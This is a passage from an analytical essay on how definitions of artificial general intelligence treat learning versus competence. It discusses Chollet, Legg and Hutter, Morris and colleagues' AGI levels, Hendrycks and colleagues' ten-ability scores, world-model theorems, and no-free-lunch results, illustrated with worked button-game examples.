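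Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, agree with Wang that coping with too little knowledge is a key sign of intelligence, but think his definition leaves out "Resilient Experts", systems with so much knowledge and so many backup methods that they never run short. Bees come close to this in navigation, using landmarks, the position of the sun, the polarisation of light on cloudy days, and a record of how far and in which direction they have flown. Wang could reply that navigation is only one task and that his definition concerns a system's overall situation. Crosby and Shevlin answer that they can imagine an expert with plentiful knowledge in every domain, which would still be intelligent.

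Crosby and Shevlin also describe "Fragile Geniuses", such as a composer who writes brilliant symphonies but can't reliably feed or clothe himself. They think most people today are fragile too, because without their culture's knowledge and technology they would struggle to find food or build a shelter. Yet modern life has allowed people to develop quantum mechanics and aeronautical engineering. They conclude that a definition of intelligence should give more weight to the difficulty of the tasks a system can solve.

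One could reply with Chollet's distinction between a process and its product. A human expert seems intelligent because people know that she had to learn her skills. Crosby and Shevlin call the Resilient Expert's abilities a "hard-won achievement", which suggests that they too are impressed by how it got them. If a programmer had typed in all the answers, it would be natural to admire the programmer instead.

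This explains much of the intuition, but probably not all of it. Suppose a brain injury leaves a doctor unable to learn anything new, but she still diagnoses unusual cases as well as ever. Most people would say that she is still intelligent. She reasons about each patient, and it is hard to see why this should stop counting as intelligence because she won't remember it tomorrow. Chollet can accept that she is highly skilled and reserve "intelligence" for the ability to learn, which she lost, but this departs from ordinary usage.

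A definition can also require both learning and performance. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, draws on Legg and Hutter and on Chollet to define general intelligence as the capacity "to acquire and deploy competencies across any domain of tasks", given enough time and information. The fast learner who never becomes competent doesn't meet this definition. But allowing enough time and information removes Chollet's emphasis on efficiency, so a system that takes a thousand years to learn to cook could qualify. The finished expert still doesn't qualify, because it can't acquire new competencies.

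## General intelligence as the range of tasks a system can already do

An expert that can no longer learn is not intelligent by Chollet's definition or Wang's, but it may be intelligent by a definition based only on what a system can do now. Many definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly the breadth of human abilities, are of this kind. Some leave learning out, while others include it among the abilities they require.

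### Outperforming people at work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) quotes an earlier, similar proposal by the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson. He wanted to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, with an "employment test" of whether machines can do the jobs people do.

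OpenAI's definition doesn't mention learning. A system would qualify whether it came with every skill it needed or learned each job after starting it. But much paid work involves learning. A bookkeeper who joins a family firm has to find out which customers always pay late and how the owner likes the accounts laid out, and nobody could have taught her this at college. A system that couldn't learn such things would do her job worse, so the definition may require some learning in practice.

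Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, compare nine definitions of AGI, including OpenAI's, which is based on economically valuable work. They like that OpenAI's definition offers a way to measure performance without prescribing how a system does the work. But some abilities that seem to be part of intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear economic value. A capable system also creates no economic value until people use it, and they might decide not to for legal or ethical reasons.

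### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues, who include Legg, rate systems by performance and generality instead. An "emerging" system does about as well as an unskilled person. A "competent" one matches at least the median skilled adult, an "expert" one the 90th percentile and an "exceptional" one the 99th, while a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. The percentiles count only adults with the relevant skill, so a system's written English is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English.

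Morris and colleagues classify AI systems as either narrow or general. They rated AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman but narrow, and the ChatGPT of 2023 as general but only emerging. According to Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, their 2025 update still found no competent AGI. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think two categories of generality are too few and propose five, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied the tasks are.

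Morris and colleagues want a definition of AGI to cover capabilities, not the processes behind them. They still call the ability to learn new skills "essential to generality", which is consistent because they treat learning as a testable capability like any other. They consider it essential because nobody can optimise a system in advance for every possible use. This practical argument gets stronger as the range of uses grows.

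They don't fully enforce the requirement in their rating system. A competent AGI has to reach the standard on most cognitive tasks, but they leave open whether those must include particular tasks, such as learning. They also rated ChatGPT as general, although its parameters stayed fixed in use and it could learn only in context, by using what is in its input to improve at a task. Adaptive behaviour therefore seems to be enough for the lowest level.

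Morris and colleagues think their "competent AGI" fits both Legg's definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do, and Murray Shanahan's, an AI that can *learn* to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human. Goldfeder and colleagues would class the first definition under doing and the second under learning. If Morris and colleagues are right that no system can do so much without learning, this difference matters less than it seems.

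### Ten abilities and a missing memory

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. It separates this from economic value, since the iPhone has generated billions of dollars without being intelligent. Its list of ten abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of data on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system needs all 100 to count as AGI.

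| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

OpenAI has since released much stronger models, so the totals are out of date, but they still show how the definition treats learning. Most learning falls under long-term memory storage, which Hendrycks and colleagues describe as the ability to continually learn new information. A tester might ask the system what it discussed with someone yesterday, or tell it to format a balance sheet to a standard mentioned earlier in the week. These tasks require a lasting change in the system, and both models scored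 zero in this category.

Adaptive behaviour has its own entry under on-the-spot reasoning, worth only 1 point. The example is a card-sorting test in which the system must work out the sorting rule from feedback on whether each answer was right. GPT-5 scored zero on this too. Learning a task the system wasn't prepared for has no separate entry. The nearest equivalent is the rest of on-the-spot reasoning, which uses problems that nobody can solve by learned habits alone.

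Learning therefore accounts for only about 11 of the 100 points, but a system can't be an AGI without those points. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90 while storing no new long-term memories, and would have a kind of "amnesia". They recommend publishing the score for each ability as well as the total.

Developers can partly make up for a missing memory by giving a model a very long input, such as a program's entire code, so that it can look up what it has not learned. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", and expect this one to fail on tasks that build on days or weeks of experience. Someone who judges systems purely by performance has reason to mark the workaround down only if it does fail, which would show up in a test lasting several weeks. Hendrycks and colleagues also want to know whether a system has the underlying abilities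 that people have.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits this definition with a precise standard of comparison and well-tested methods, but finds it unclear whether a system qualifies if it performs well only when someone prompts it.

### Google DeepMind's faculties and Legg's minimal AGI

Legg came up with the term "artificial general intelligence" in 2001 for the title of a book that Goertzel was preparing. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) quotes the book's definition, which explicitly required AGI systems to be able to solve many complex problems and also to "learn to solve new problems that they didn't know about" when they were created.

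Burnell and colleagues, a Google DeepMind group that again includes Legg, now divide general intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generating outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine these. An AGI should be able to learn in several ways, including from rewards, from practice and from watching others. They also distinguish learning from memory. A system has failed at learning if it recalls old facts but can't update them, whereas losing new facts after taking them in is a failure of memory.

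They propose giving the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then reporting what share of people the system beats in each faculty. They don't combine the results into an overall score, so excellent perception can't compensate for poor learning. A system that lags behind people in even one faculty doesn't match the generality of human intelligence, so learning, one of the ten faculties, is a requirement. They add in a footnote that truly robust systems should be able to keep acquiring and retaining knowledge and skills over time. They also list learning among the areas that still lack good tests.

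In a December 2025 podcast interview, Legg described a three-stage scale, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as composing symphonies or developing new scientific theories. The third stage is superintelligence. Legg had earlier described AGI as a system that outperforms the typical person at virtually every cognitive task people can usually do. In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, Marcus complained that this description changed the criteria the two of them had discussed publicly a year before.

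The 2007 measure gives every agent a score without treating humans specially, while minimal AGI is a threshold based on what ordinary people can do. Minimal AGI covers far fewer tasks than the set of all computable environments, and Legg's description of it does not mention learning. But most people can learn a card game from a friend or find their way around a new workplace. If these count as cognitive tasks, as they do in the Google DeepMind framework, minimal AGI requires learning because people can learn, not because success would be impossible without it.

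### Generality without a hidden quantity

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would stop trying to measure intelligence altogether. They define a model's generality as its expected performance over a distribution of tasks:

$$\text{generality}(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}\,[f_M(t)]$$

$M$ is the model, $f_M(t)$ is its performance on task $t$, scored from 0 to 1, and $Q$ gives the probability of each task. Suppose 60 per cent of the requests in an office are for summaries, 30 per cent for translations and 10 per cent for spreadsheets. A model that scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 on these has a generality of 0.8. Like universal intelligence, generality is a weighted sum of performance, but its weights can reflect what people need done instead of simplicity.

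Dhar and colleagues reject the assumption that a fixed set of tasks can permanently represent ability. They also argue that evaluators don't need a hidden property called intelligence to explain success, though they accept that it may exist. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which could reflect a common cause or overlap in what the tests demand.

Dhar and colleagues illustrate this with three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The first aims for the best average performance across all three sports. The second prepares a robot only for handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. The third tries to give a robot a general "athletic intelligence", but the sports have conflicting requirements. Dhar and colleagues conclude that the first engineer succeeds without either assumption. But that engineer knew about all three sports and could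 have installed a separate program for each. The robot would then have high expected performance without learning any sport.

An average can also hide important differences. Two models might both succeed at 80 per cent of tasks, one failing only the hardest and the other failing some of the easiest. Dhar and colleagues therefore want evaluators to report how success changes with difficulty, as well as the average.

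### Why judge a system by its competence?

A system's effect on the world depends on what it can do. A translator loses the same work to a program that learned French from millions of documents as to an equally capable one whose developers wrote all the rules by hand. A program that can break into a hospital's network is dangerous however it acquired that ability.

Competence is also easier to check than learning. Measuring how efficiently a system learns, as Chollet proposes, requires knowing what it started with, and developers often do not disclose how their systems work. Testers can check competence by setting a task and looking at the result. Morris and colleagues point out that testers can show a system falls short by finding tasks that people can typically do and it can't. Dhar and colleagues calculate that averaging over $n$ independent tasks cuts the error in the estimated success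 rate by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$. If a system succeeds at 90 out of 100 randomly drawn tasks, its true success rate is probably between 84 and 96 per cent.

The argument from effects is less convincing for systems that can learn, because they may soon be able to do things they can't do today. Someone predicting a system's effects over the next year needs to know both what it can do now and how well it learns.

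Checking competence also requires agreement on the tasks. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test, and that no test is generally accepted. The model scored 97.6 per cent on the top tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, but 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer. Constantin's *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (2026) reports that Legg thought it was too early to declare AGI achieved. The institute's launch essay, which Legg signed as a director, sets the standard for AGI as having all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain.

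### Preparing for the list

Legg and Hutter's objection to fixed sets of tests applies to these definitions too, because developers can prepare a system for every task on a list. Hendrycks and colleagues note that companies sometimes train models on data very similar to the tests, and therefore advise evaluators to reword questions or replace them with similar ones. Burnell and colleagues want testers to keep the questions private. These precautions make it harder to memorise answers, but developers can still prepare a system for each kind of task.

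One reply is that a long enough list of tasks must include learning, because people can learn. Morris and colleagues also want a "living benchmark", to which testers keep adding new tasks.

How much learning this requires depends on how the testers set the tasks. In Goertzel's "robot college student test", which MIRI also describes, a robot enrols at a university, takes classes as humans do and gets a degree. A robot that already knew the whole syllabus could graduate without learning anything from the lectures.

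Testers can avoid this by making up the material. Suppose they invent 20 words and pair them at random with 20 everyday objects. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to do this, so developers can't realistically guess the right one, and the system has to get it from the lesson. This tests adaptive behaviour. If the testers ask again a week later, without repeating the lesson or supplying notes, the system must also have changed in a lasting way to answer correctly.

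A programmer who knows the format can still write a short routine that stores pairs of words and objects. To test whether a system can learn a task it wasn't prepared for, testers need a task that is also new to the system's developers, as Chollet requires. A living benchmark, which is updated with new tasks, can supply one, but it is no longer a fixed list.

Passing the learning tasks must also be compulsory. Burnell and colleagues' profile would show that a system lags behind people in learning, but an average might not. If learning tasks made up 2 per cent of Dhar and colleagues' distribution, a system that failed every one of them could still score 0.98.

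## Does success across environments require learning?

Legg and Hutter regard learning as implicit in their definition of intelligence, but Goldfeder and colleagues think the definition puts ability before adaptability. They also reject the definition as infeasible because, they argue, no system with finite resources could be strong at so many tasks.

The point about finite resources supports Legg and Hutter more than it undermines them. If nobody can equip a finite agent for every task beforehand, an agent that does well at most of them must learn some of what it needs along the way. The objection works only if "ability" means something the agent has before it starts, but Legg and Hutter's formula counts a reward the same whether the agent earned it with prior knowledge or with something it discovered along the way. The wording of the definition therefore doesn't settle the disagreement,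 and one has to work out how high an agent could score without learning.

### Ten buttons

Suppose a machine has ten buttons. One of them pays 1 every time someone presses it, and the other nine never pay. The paying button is equally likely to be any of the ten, and the player has 100 rounds. In Legg and Hutter's terms, this is a family of ten environments with equal weights. (To keep the total reward within their limit of 1, each payout would have to be a hundredth.)

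A player who ignores the results has a one in ten chance of a payout in every round, and so earns 10 on average. This is true whether the player presses the same button every time, presses buttons at random, or cycles through all ten.

A player who tries the buttons in turn and stays with the one that pays does far better. This player wastes between zero and nine rounds, or 4.5 on average, and earns 95.5. With $n$ buttons and at least $n$ rounds, the averages are

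$$\text{ignoring results: } \frac{T}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{trying in turn: } T - \frac{n-1}{2}$$

where $T$ is the number of rounds. The advantage depends heavily on how long the game lasts.

| Rounds | Ignoring results | Trying in turn | Knowing the button beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 5.5 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 95.5 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 995.5 | 1,000 |

The ability to learn gives no advantage in a single round. After 1,000 rounds, the player who had to find the button scores within half a per cent of one who knew it from the start.

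All ten machines look identical before the first press, so the player's first choice can't depend on which machine it is. Only the results of pressing differ. An agent that ignores those results behaves the same way on every machine, and each press can be right for only one of them. More generally, when environments that need different actions look alike at first, a high score across them requires adaptive behaviour. The equal weights matter too, because if one button were much more likely than the others to give the reward, an agent could do well by always pressing it.

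Experience also has to be informative. If the machine picked a new paying button at random before every round, past results would not help predict the next button, and every strategy would earn 10 on average.

A player doesn't need to adapt if the machines can be told apart by a visible label that correctly names the paying button. The fixed rule "press the button on the label" then earns 100 without any trials. But suppose half the labels name the paying button and the other half name the button just before it. A player who always follows the label earns 50 on average, while one who tries the labelled button and moves on to the next if it doesn't pay earns 99.5. Legg and Hutter's set of environments contains accurate labels, misleading ones and ones in every possible code, so labels can't remove the need to adapt across the whole set.

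### When the paying button moves

The button player's one-line rule is to stay with a button after it pays out and otherwise try the next one. Whoever wrote the rule already knew that one button would keep paying out. Like the coin player, the button player gets only a missing number from experience.

To see how much this preparation matters, suppose that the paying button now moves one place along after every round, returning to the first button after the tenth. The old rule does terribly, because after each miss the player and the paying button both move one place along, so the player never catches up. The only possible payout comes in the first round, and the average total over 100 rounds is 0.1. Somebody who pressed the same button every round would earn 10, because that button pays once every ten rounds. Somebody who understood the pattern could wait at one button until it paid and then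 follow the paying button, which would again earn 95.5 on average.

An agent can therefore adapt perfectly in one family of environments and, in another, do a hundred times worse than a player who never adapts. Doing well with the fixed button requires adaptive behaviour, but not the ability to learn a task the agent wasn't prepared for. A designer who foresaw both machines could give an agent a rule for checking which kind it is facing, but that agent would again be using a prepared method to find a missing fact.

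The set of all computable environments contains infinitely many such variations, so no designer could list them all. This favours agents with a very general method, such as AIXI, which would eventually cope with either machine although Hutter did not design it for buttons. But it doesn't prove that every high-scoring agent has such a method. An agent prepared for many patterns loses rewards only in environments with other patterns, and the size of the loss depends on the weight of those environments.

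High scores don't require lasting change either, since the button player could rely on a written record, like the coin player with the score sheet. An agent also gets no credit for what it carries over from one environment to the next, because each term in Legg and Hutter's sum starts with an empty history. In the practical test they consider, which goes from the simplest environments to more complex ones, they want the testers to reset the agent each time so that it can't "cheat" by learning how the testers generate the environments. A person who has played a hundred board games usually picks up the next one faster, but resetting would remove that benefit.

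### An answer for every history

Legg and Hutter report an argument by the philosopher Ned Block, who described a machine that could pass the Turing test using only an enormous table of questions and answers, seemingly without learning or thinking. The table would be far too big to build, but it would be finite, so the machine is logically possible. Since the machine seems to have no real intelligence, Block concludes that passing the test does not establish intelligence.

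Legg and Hutter accept that Block's objection could apply to their measure, as it could to any test of outward behaviour. They reply that they "simply do not care" how an agent achieves its score. They also mention computer scientist David Dowe's proposal to make the Turing test require a compressed representation of the subject, which a plain table lacks. That would exclude Block's machine, but the test would no longer judge behaviour alone.

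Block's table contains answers to questions. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the equivalent is a table with a ready-made action for every possible history. For the original ten-button machine, it might begin like this:

- No rounds yet: press button 1.
- Button 1 did not pay: press button 2.
- Button 1 did not pay, then button 2 paid: press button 2.

A table of 955 rows covers every history that an agent following it can encounter in 100 rounds. The agent earns 95.5 on average, the same as the player who tries the buttons in turn. Its behaviour adapts, since its choice in round 50 depends on which button gave a reward earlier. The table's entries never change, but the agent uses a different row as its history changes. As with AIXI, whether the agent undergoes lasting change depends on whether its record of the history counts as part of the agent.

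Suppose a learning agent never acts at random. In principle, a table could list what it would do after each possible history. The table would have the same policy as the learner, so it would get the same reward in every environment. Some environments go on forever, so a complete table would be infinitely long, but a finite one could come arbitrarily close to the learner's score. Legg and Hutter's formula gives the learner and the complete table the same score, so a high score can't require anything more than adaptive behaviour.

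The size of the table makes this exception very theoretical. Suppose an agent receives one of two observations every second. After five minutes, or 300 steps, there are $2^{300}$, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, possible sequences of observations, and the table needs an entry for each one for that step alone. The observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms, so each atom would have to store about 20 billion entries.

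A builder could shrink the table by merging entries. In the button game, "if a button has given a reward, press it again" replaces hundreds of rows. But a short rule that works out the action from the history is an algorithm, not a lookup table, and most people would call an algorithm a learning algorithm if it finds whatever in its history will help it get more reward. Somebody also has to fill in the table, most obviously by running a learner on every possible history and copying its actions. In practice, an agent has to process its experience to succeed for long in environments it can't identify beforehand. Small tables like the one for the button game are feasible only because the designer has already ruled out almost every environment.

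### What a doctor's decisions reveal

Another argument that general success requires learning starts from what a successful agent must know. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representation of it. People who disagree often cite the "good regulator theorem", which Conant and Ashby published in 1970. The theorem shows that, under strong assumptions, the best controller always responds to a given state in the same way. Even a controller that does the same thing in every state meets this condition, so the theorem does not prove, as they claim, that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it.

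Two more recent theorems, by researchers at Google DeepMind, come closer to the popular claim. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) considered agents that keep making good decisions when their environment changes. They proved that an observer who knows how an agent's decisions are scored can reconstruct a causal model of the environment by watching those decisions under enough different changes. A causal model describes which things influence which, and how strongly, so it also predicts the effects of interventions.

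The proof finds the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose a doctor has to decide whether to give an antibiotic before test results arrive. Giving it scores 1 if the patient is infected and −1 if not, and withholding it scores 0, so she should give it whenever more than half of such patients are infected. An observer tells her that a share $q$ of today's patients come from a town where nobody has had a certain vaccine, and that the rest come from a place where nobody is infected. She can't tell where each patient comes from.

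She gives the antibiotic only when $q$ is high. If she switches at $q = 0.625$, the infection rate in the unvaccinated town must be 80 per cent, because $0.625 \times 0.8 = 0.5$. The observer then replaces this town with one where everybody has had the vaccine. If she now switches at about 0.833, the infection rate there must be 60 per cent. The observer has found out that the vaccine reduces infection, and by how much, without asking her about vaccines.

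Richens and Everitt extend this method to larger networks of causes, under several assumptions:

- The agent's decision does not affect the parts of the environment that determine its score. In the example, the antibiotic can't change whether the patient was infected when the doctor made her decision. Most problems in which an agent controls its surroundings do not meet this condition, though Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to them.
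- The best decision depends on how the environment works. If one decision were always best, the agent would not need to know anything.
- The agent does well after every change in a large set. The set includes fixing or altering any variable in the environment, and every random mixture of such changes.
- Somebody tells the agent what has changed, and it has to decide without any practice in the new conditions.

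If the agent always makes the best possible decision, the observer can use its choices to work out the causal model of everything that affects its score, for almost all tasks of this kind. The exceptions need finely balanced numbers, as when a variable affects how widely the score varies but never its average. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the observer gets an approximate model and may miss weak causal links. The model's error grows in proportion to the agent's shortfall, as long as the shortfall is small. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions after such changes.

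### What reaching many goals reveals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) covers agents whose actions do affect their environment. These agents have to achieve many different goals in one environment that always works the same way. A goal can be a sequence of steps and can include alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault.

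The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that it always sees the current state in full. It also assumes that the agent does not act at random. For every goal with up to $n$ steps, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. If $\delta$ is 0.1, it succeeds at least 90 per cent as often as a perfect agent would.

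An observer can extract a model from such an agent by giving it a choice of two goals. For example, a robot might stand in front of a gate with a lever that opens it 70 per cent of the time. The goals are to press a green button and then have the gate open at most $k$ times in 100 pulls of the lever, or to press a red button and then have it open more than $k$ times.

If $k$ is 20, a competent robot presses red, since the gate will almost certainly open more than 20 times. If $k$ is 95, it presses green. As the observer raises $k$, the robot switches from red to green around 70, which shows that the gate opens about 70 per cent of the time. By asking similar questions about every state, action and result, the observer can work out how likely each action is to lead to each result. Richens and colleagues call this set of probabilities a world model, because someone who has it can simulate the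 environment.

If $p$ is the true probability and $\hat p$ the observer's estimate, the error is at most

$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

A goal of 100 pulls has 201 steps, because each pull takes two steps, getting to the lever and getting a result, and pressing the button takes one more. With $\delta = 0.1$, the estimate of the gate's probability is within about 5 percentage points of the truth for 100 pulls and within half a point for 10,000. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as a perfect one would give an estimate within 1.5 points over 10,000 pulls. The longer the goals an agent can handle, the more accurate the model in its policy must be.

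This isn't true of an agent that only has to get the next step right. To open the gate in one step, a robot may need to know that pulling the lever works more often than kicking the gate, but not how often either works. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind reveals nothing useful about the probabilities. Such an agent needs only a list of the best action for each immediate goal.

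They also tested the method on an agent in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent trained on records of random behaviour, and with more records it could handle longer goals. The extracted model became more accurate at about the rate the theorem predicts, even though the agent always failed completely at some goals and so did not meet the theorem's conditions. This suggests the result doesn't depend on agents being as reliable as the proof assumes, at least in small environments.

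Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, dropped two of the assumptions, so his version also covers agents that see only part of their environment and agents that sometimes act at random. For random agents, $\delta$ has to be below one half, because a robot that tossed a coin to choose between the red and green buttons, then pursued the chosen goal perfectly, would succeed at least half as often as the best possible robot without knowing anything about how often the gate opens. Cifuentes also showed that an agent needs to handle far fewer goals than the original statement of the theorem requires, though Richens and colleagues had already noted that their proof uses only a small number of them.

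### Learned or built in

Both Google DeepMind papers conclude that a capable agent must have "learned" a model of its environment, and later work repeats the word. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), for example, cites the 2025 theorem as proof that any sufficiently general agent "must have learned a world model". If "learned" meant acquired from experience, these results would show that general success requires learning.

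Richens and Everitt explain that the agent in their proof has learned a policy that is "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, and that they specify only the policy, not how the agent came to have it. Richens and colleagues write that their theorem shows a world model "encoded in the agent's policy", however the agent was trained or designed. They add that it doesn't show whether the agent uses the model to plan, or what the agent can be said to know. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) more carefully describes action policies as "implicitly containing" a model of the world.

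An engineer could give an agent such a model without the agent learning anything. Suppose she pulls the lever a few thousand times, finds that the gate opens 70 per cent of the time, and programs the robot to press green if $k$ is at least 70 and red otherwise. The observer's method would recover the 70 per cent figure from the robot's choices, even though only the engineer had learned it. With enough patience she could do the same for every other probability and goal, and the theorem would apply to her robot as it does to one that trained itself.

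The robot can't acquire this knowledge while pursuing the goal, because it has to press green or red before it first pulls the lever. A robot that started without the knowledge might have a good estimate after 20 pulls, but it would already have made its choice. Richens and Everitt also do not let their agent practise after a change. The theorems therefore concern what an agent must know at the start, unlike the button game, which shows what it has to find out along the way.

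Knowing more at the start can reduce the need to learn later, because an agent with an accurate model of its environment can plan how to reach new goals. Richens and colleagues suggest that this may explain why some AI systems can do things that nobody trained them to do. Training on a limited set of tasks may force a system to represent how its environment works, and this knowledge is useful for many other tasks.

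Even so, somebody or something must have acquired the knowledge. Most current AI models acquire it in training, and the theorems give good reason to expect that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the environment it will act in. Richens and colleagues doubt that anyone can fully learn such a model of the real world, because it is too open, complex and unpredictable. They conclude that where no good model is available beforehand, an agent will have to do some of its learning while it acts, and that it can learn no faster than its surroundings respond.

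## Which environments count, and how much each one weighs

In the ten-button game, every button was equally likely to be the right one. The value of learning depends on these probabilities, or weights, as a smaller game shows.

Suppose each machine has two buttons, A and B, and the player has ten rounds. On some machines, A always gives a reward of 1 and B never gives any. On the rest, the rewards are reversed. One player always presses A. Another, the learner, starts with A and switches buttons after any press that gives no reward.

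| Machines on which A pays | Always pressing A | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 5 | 9.5 |
| 90 per cent | 9 | 9.9 |
| 99 per cent | 9.9 | 9.99 |

If $w$ is the share of machines on which A pays and $T$ is the number of rounds, the learner's average advantage is $(1-w)(T-1)$. This advantage grows with $T$, but when $w$ is 99 per cent it stays below 1 per cent of the available reward. A learner can also do worse than a player who learns nothing. If it starts with B when $w$ is 99 per cent, it earns an average of 9.01 over ten rounds, while a player who always chooses A earns 9.9.

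### No free lunch

Equal weights don't guarantee that learning helps either. It didn't help on the ten-button machine when the machine picked a new paying button at random before every round. If the two-button machine also picks at random before each of ten rounds, there are $2^{10}$, or 1,024, equally likely orders, such as AAAAAAAAAA or ABBABAAABB, and every player averages 5 across them. The learner still averages 9.5 on the two orders in which the same button always pays, but slightly less than 5 on the other 1,022, which cancels out the gain.

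Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a much more general result of this kind. In their framework, a problem gives a value to every option in a finite set. A method examines the options one at a time, and can use all the values it has seen to choose the next. They proved that all methods do equally well on average over all possible problems. For example, averaged over every possible landscape, walking downhill finds high points just as well as walking uphill, because in most of these landscapes the height of one spot has nothing to do with the height of the next.

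The theorem counts only options that a method has not examined before, so it doesn't directly cover agents, which can repeat an action that worked. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved a version for agents. It covers environments that have a finite number of states and never return to an earlier one, and it gives the same weight to all environments with the same number of states. Every agent then gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards.

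Hibbard argues that the physical world never exactly repeats itself. People can still learn from experience because new situations resemble old ones. He concludes that a useful measure of intelligence must weight environments so that agents can "predict the future from the past".

### Are uneven weights enough?

Some critics think the no-free-lunch theorem makes universal intelligence impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem assumes equal weights for all environments, which their measure doesn't use. They accept that a broader theorem might limit how well any computable agent can do, but say they know of none. They add that if people exceeded such a limit, human thought would have to involve something no computer could do.

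Yudkowsky agrees with the critics that no mind can optimise in all possible universes, since most have no order to exploit, but he replies that people operate in orderly ones.

A mathematical result supports the view that the theorem rarely applies in practice. According to Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, all methods tie on a set of equally likely problems only if shuffling the values among the options always produces another problem in the set. Sets of practical problems are unlikely to meet this condition. If you shuffled all the heights on a map of the Alps, for instance, the result would not look like a map of any real place.

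Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, answers that uneven weights are not enough by themselves, because a method does well only if it suits the problems with the most weight. Suppose nearly all the weight in the two-button game is on the order ABABABABAB. On that order, the learner wins only the first round, while the player who always presses A wins five. Wolpert extends the theorem to uneven weights, proving that a method that beats another under some sets of weights must do correspondingly worse under the others.

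Wolpert illustrates the difficulty with two scientists who test the same prediction methods on held-out data. The first uses the method that does best, and the second uses the one that does worst. Without an assumption about which problems are likely, there is no formal reason to prefer the first scientist's predictions. Wolpert notes that hardly any scientist would side with the second, though nobody has managed to state precisely the assumption behind this preference.

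Legg and Hutter's reply is therefore correct but incomplete. Their measure is exempt from the theorem because they assume that simple environments matter more, and Yudkowsky's account is exempt because he assumes an orderly world. Both assumptions are reasonable, and anyone who learns from experience makes a similar one. But they mean that learning raises an agent's universal intelligence only if the measure's weights favour environments in which the past helps predict the future.

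Goldfeder and colleagues also cite the theorem when they reject definitions that cover everything computable. They take it to mean that no single method works best on every problem. This is true, but Legg and Hutter's measure doesn't require such a method, since even AIXI is best only on the weighted average.

### The choice of reference machine

In Legg and Hutter's formula, an environment's weight depends on the length of its shortest program, which in turn depends on the programming language. Choosing a language amounts to choosing what they call the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs. A program in one language can run in another with a translator, so the shortest lengths in the two languages differ by at most the length of a translator. But each extra bit of program length halves the weight, so a 30-bit translator can change an environment's weight by a factor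 of about a billion.

Hibbard shows how someone could exploit the choice of programming language. For any environment, they could design a language in which the one-digit program "1" runs it, which gives it a weight of one half, and programs for all other environments start with a long row of zeros. With 21 zeros, those other environments together weigh less than a millionth.

If the favoured environment is chess, Deep Blue scores close to the maximum, though it can only play chess. An agent that has to work out the rules of chess from its rewards scores lower, however good it is at learning. Hibbard would avoid such results by using an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, in which short programs tend to produce environments somewhat like the physical world.

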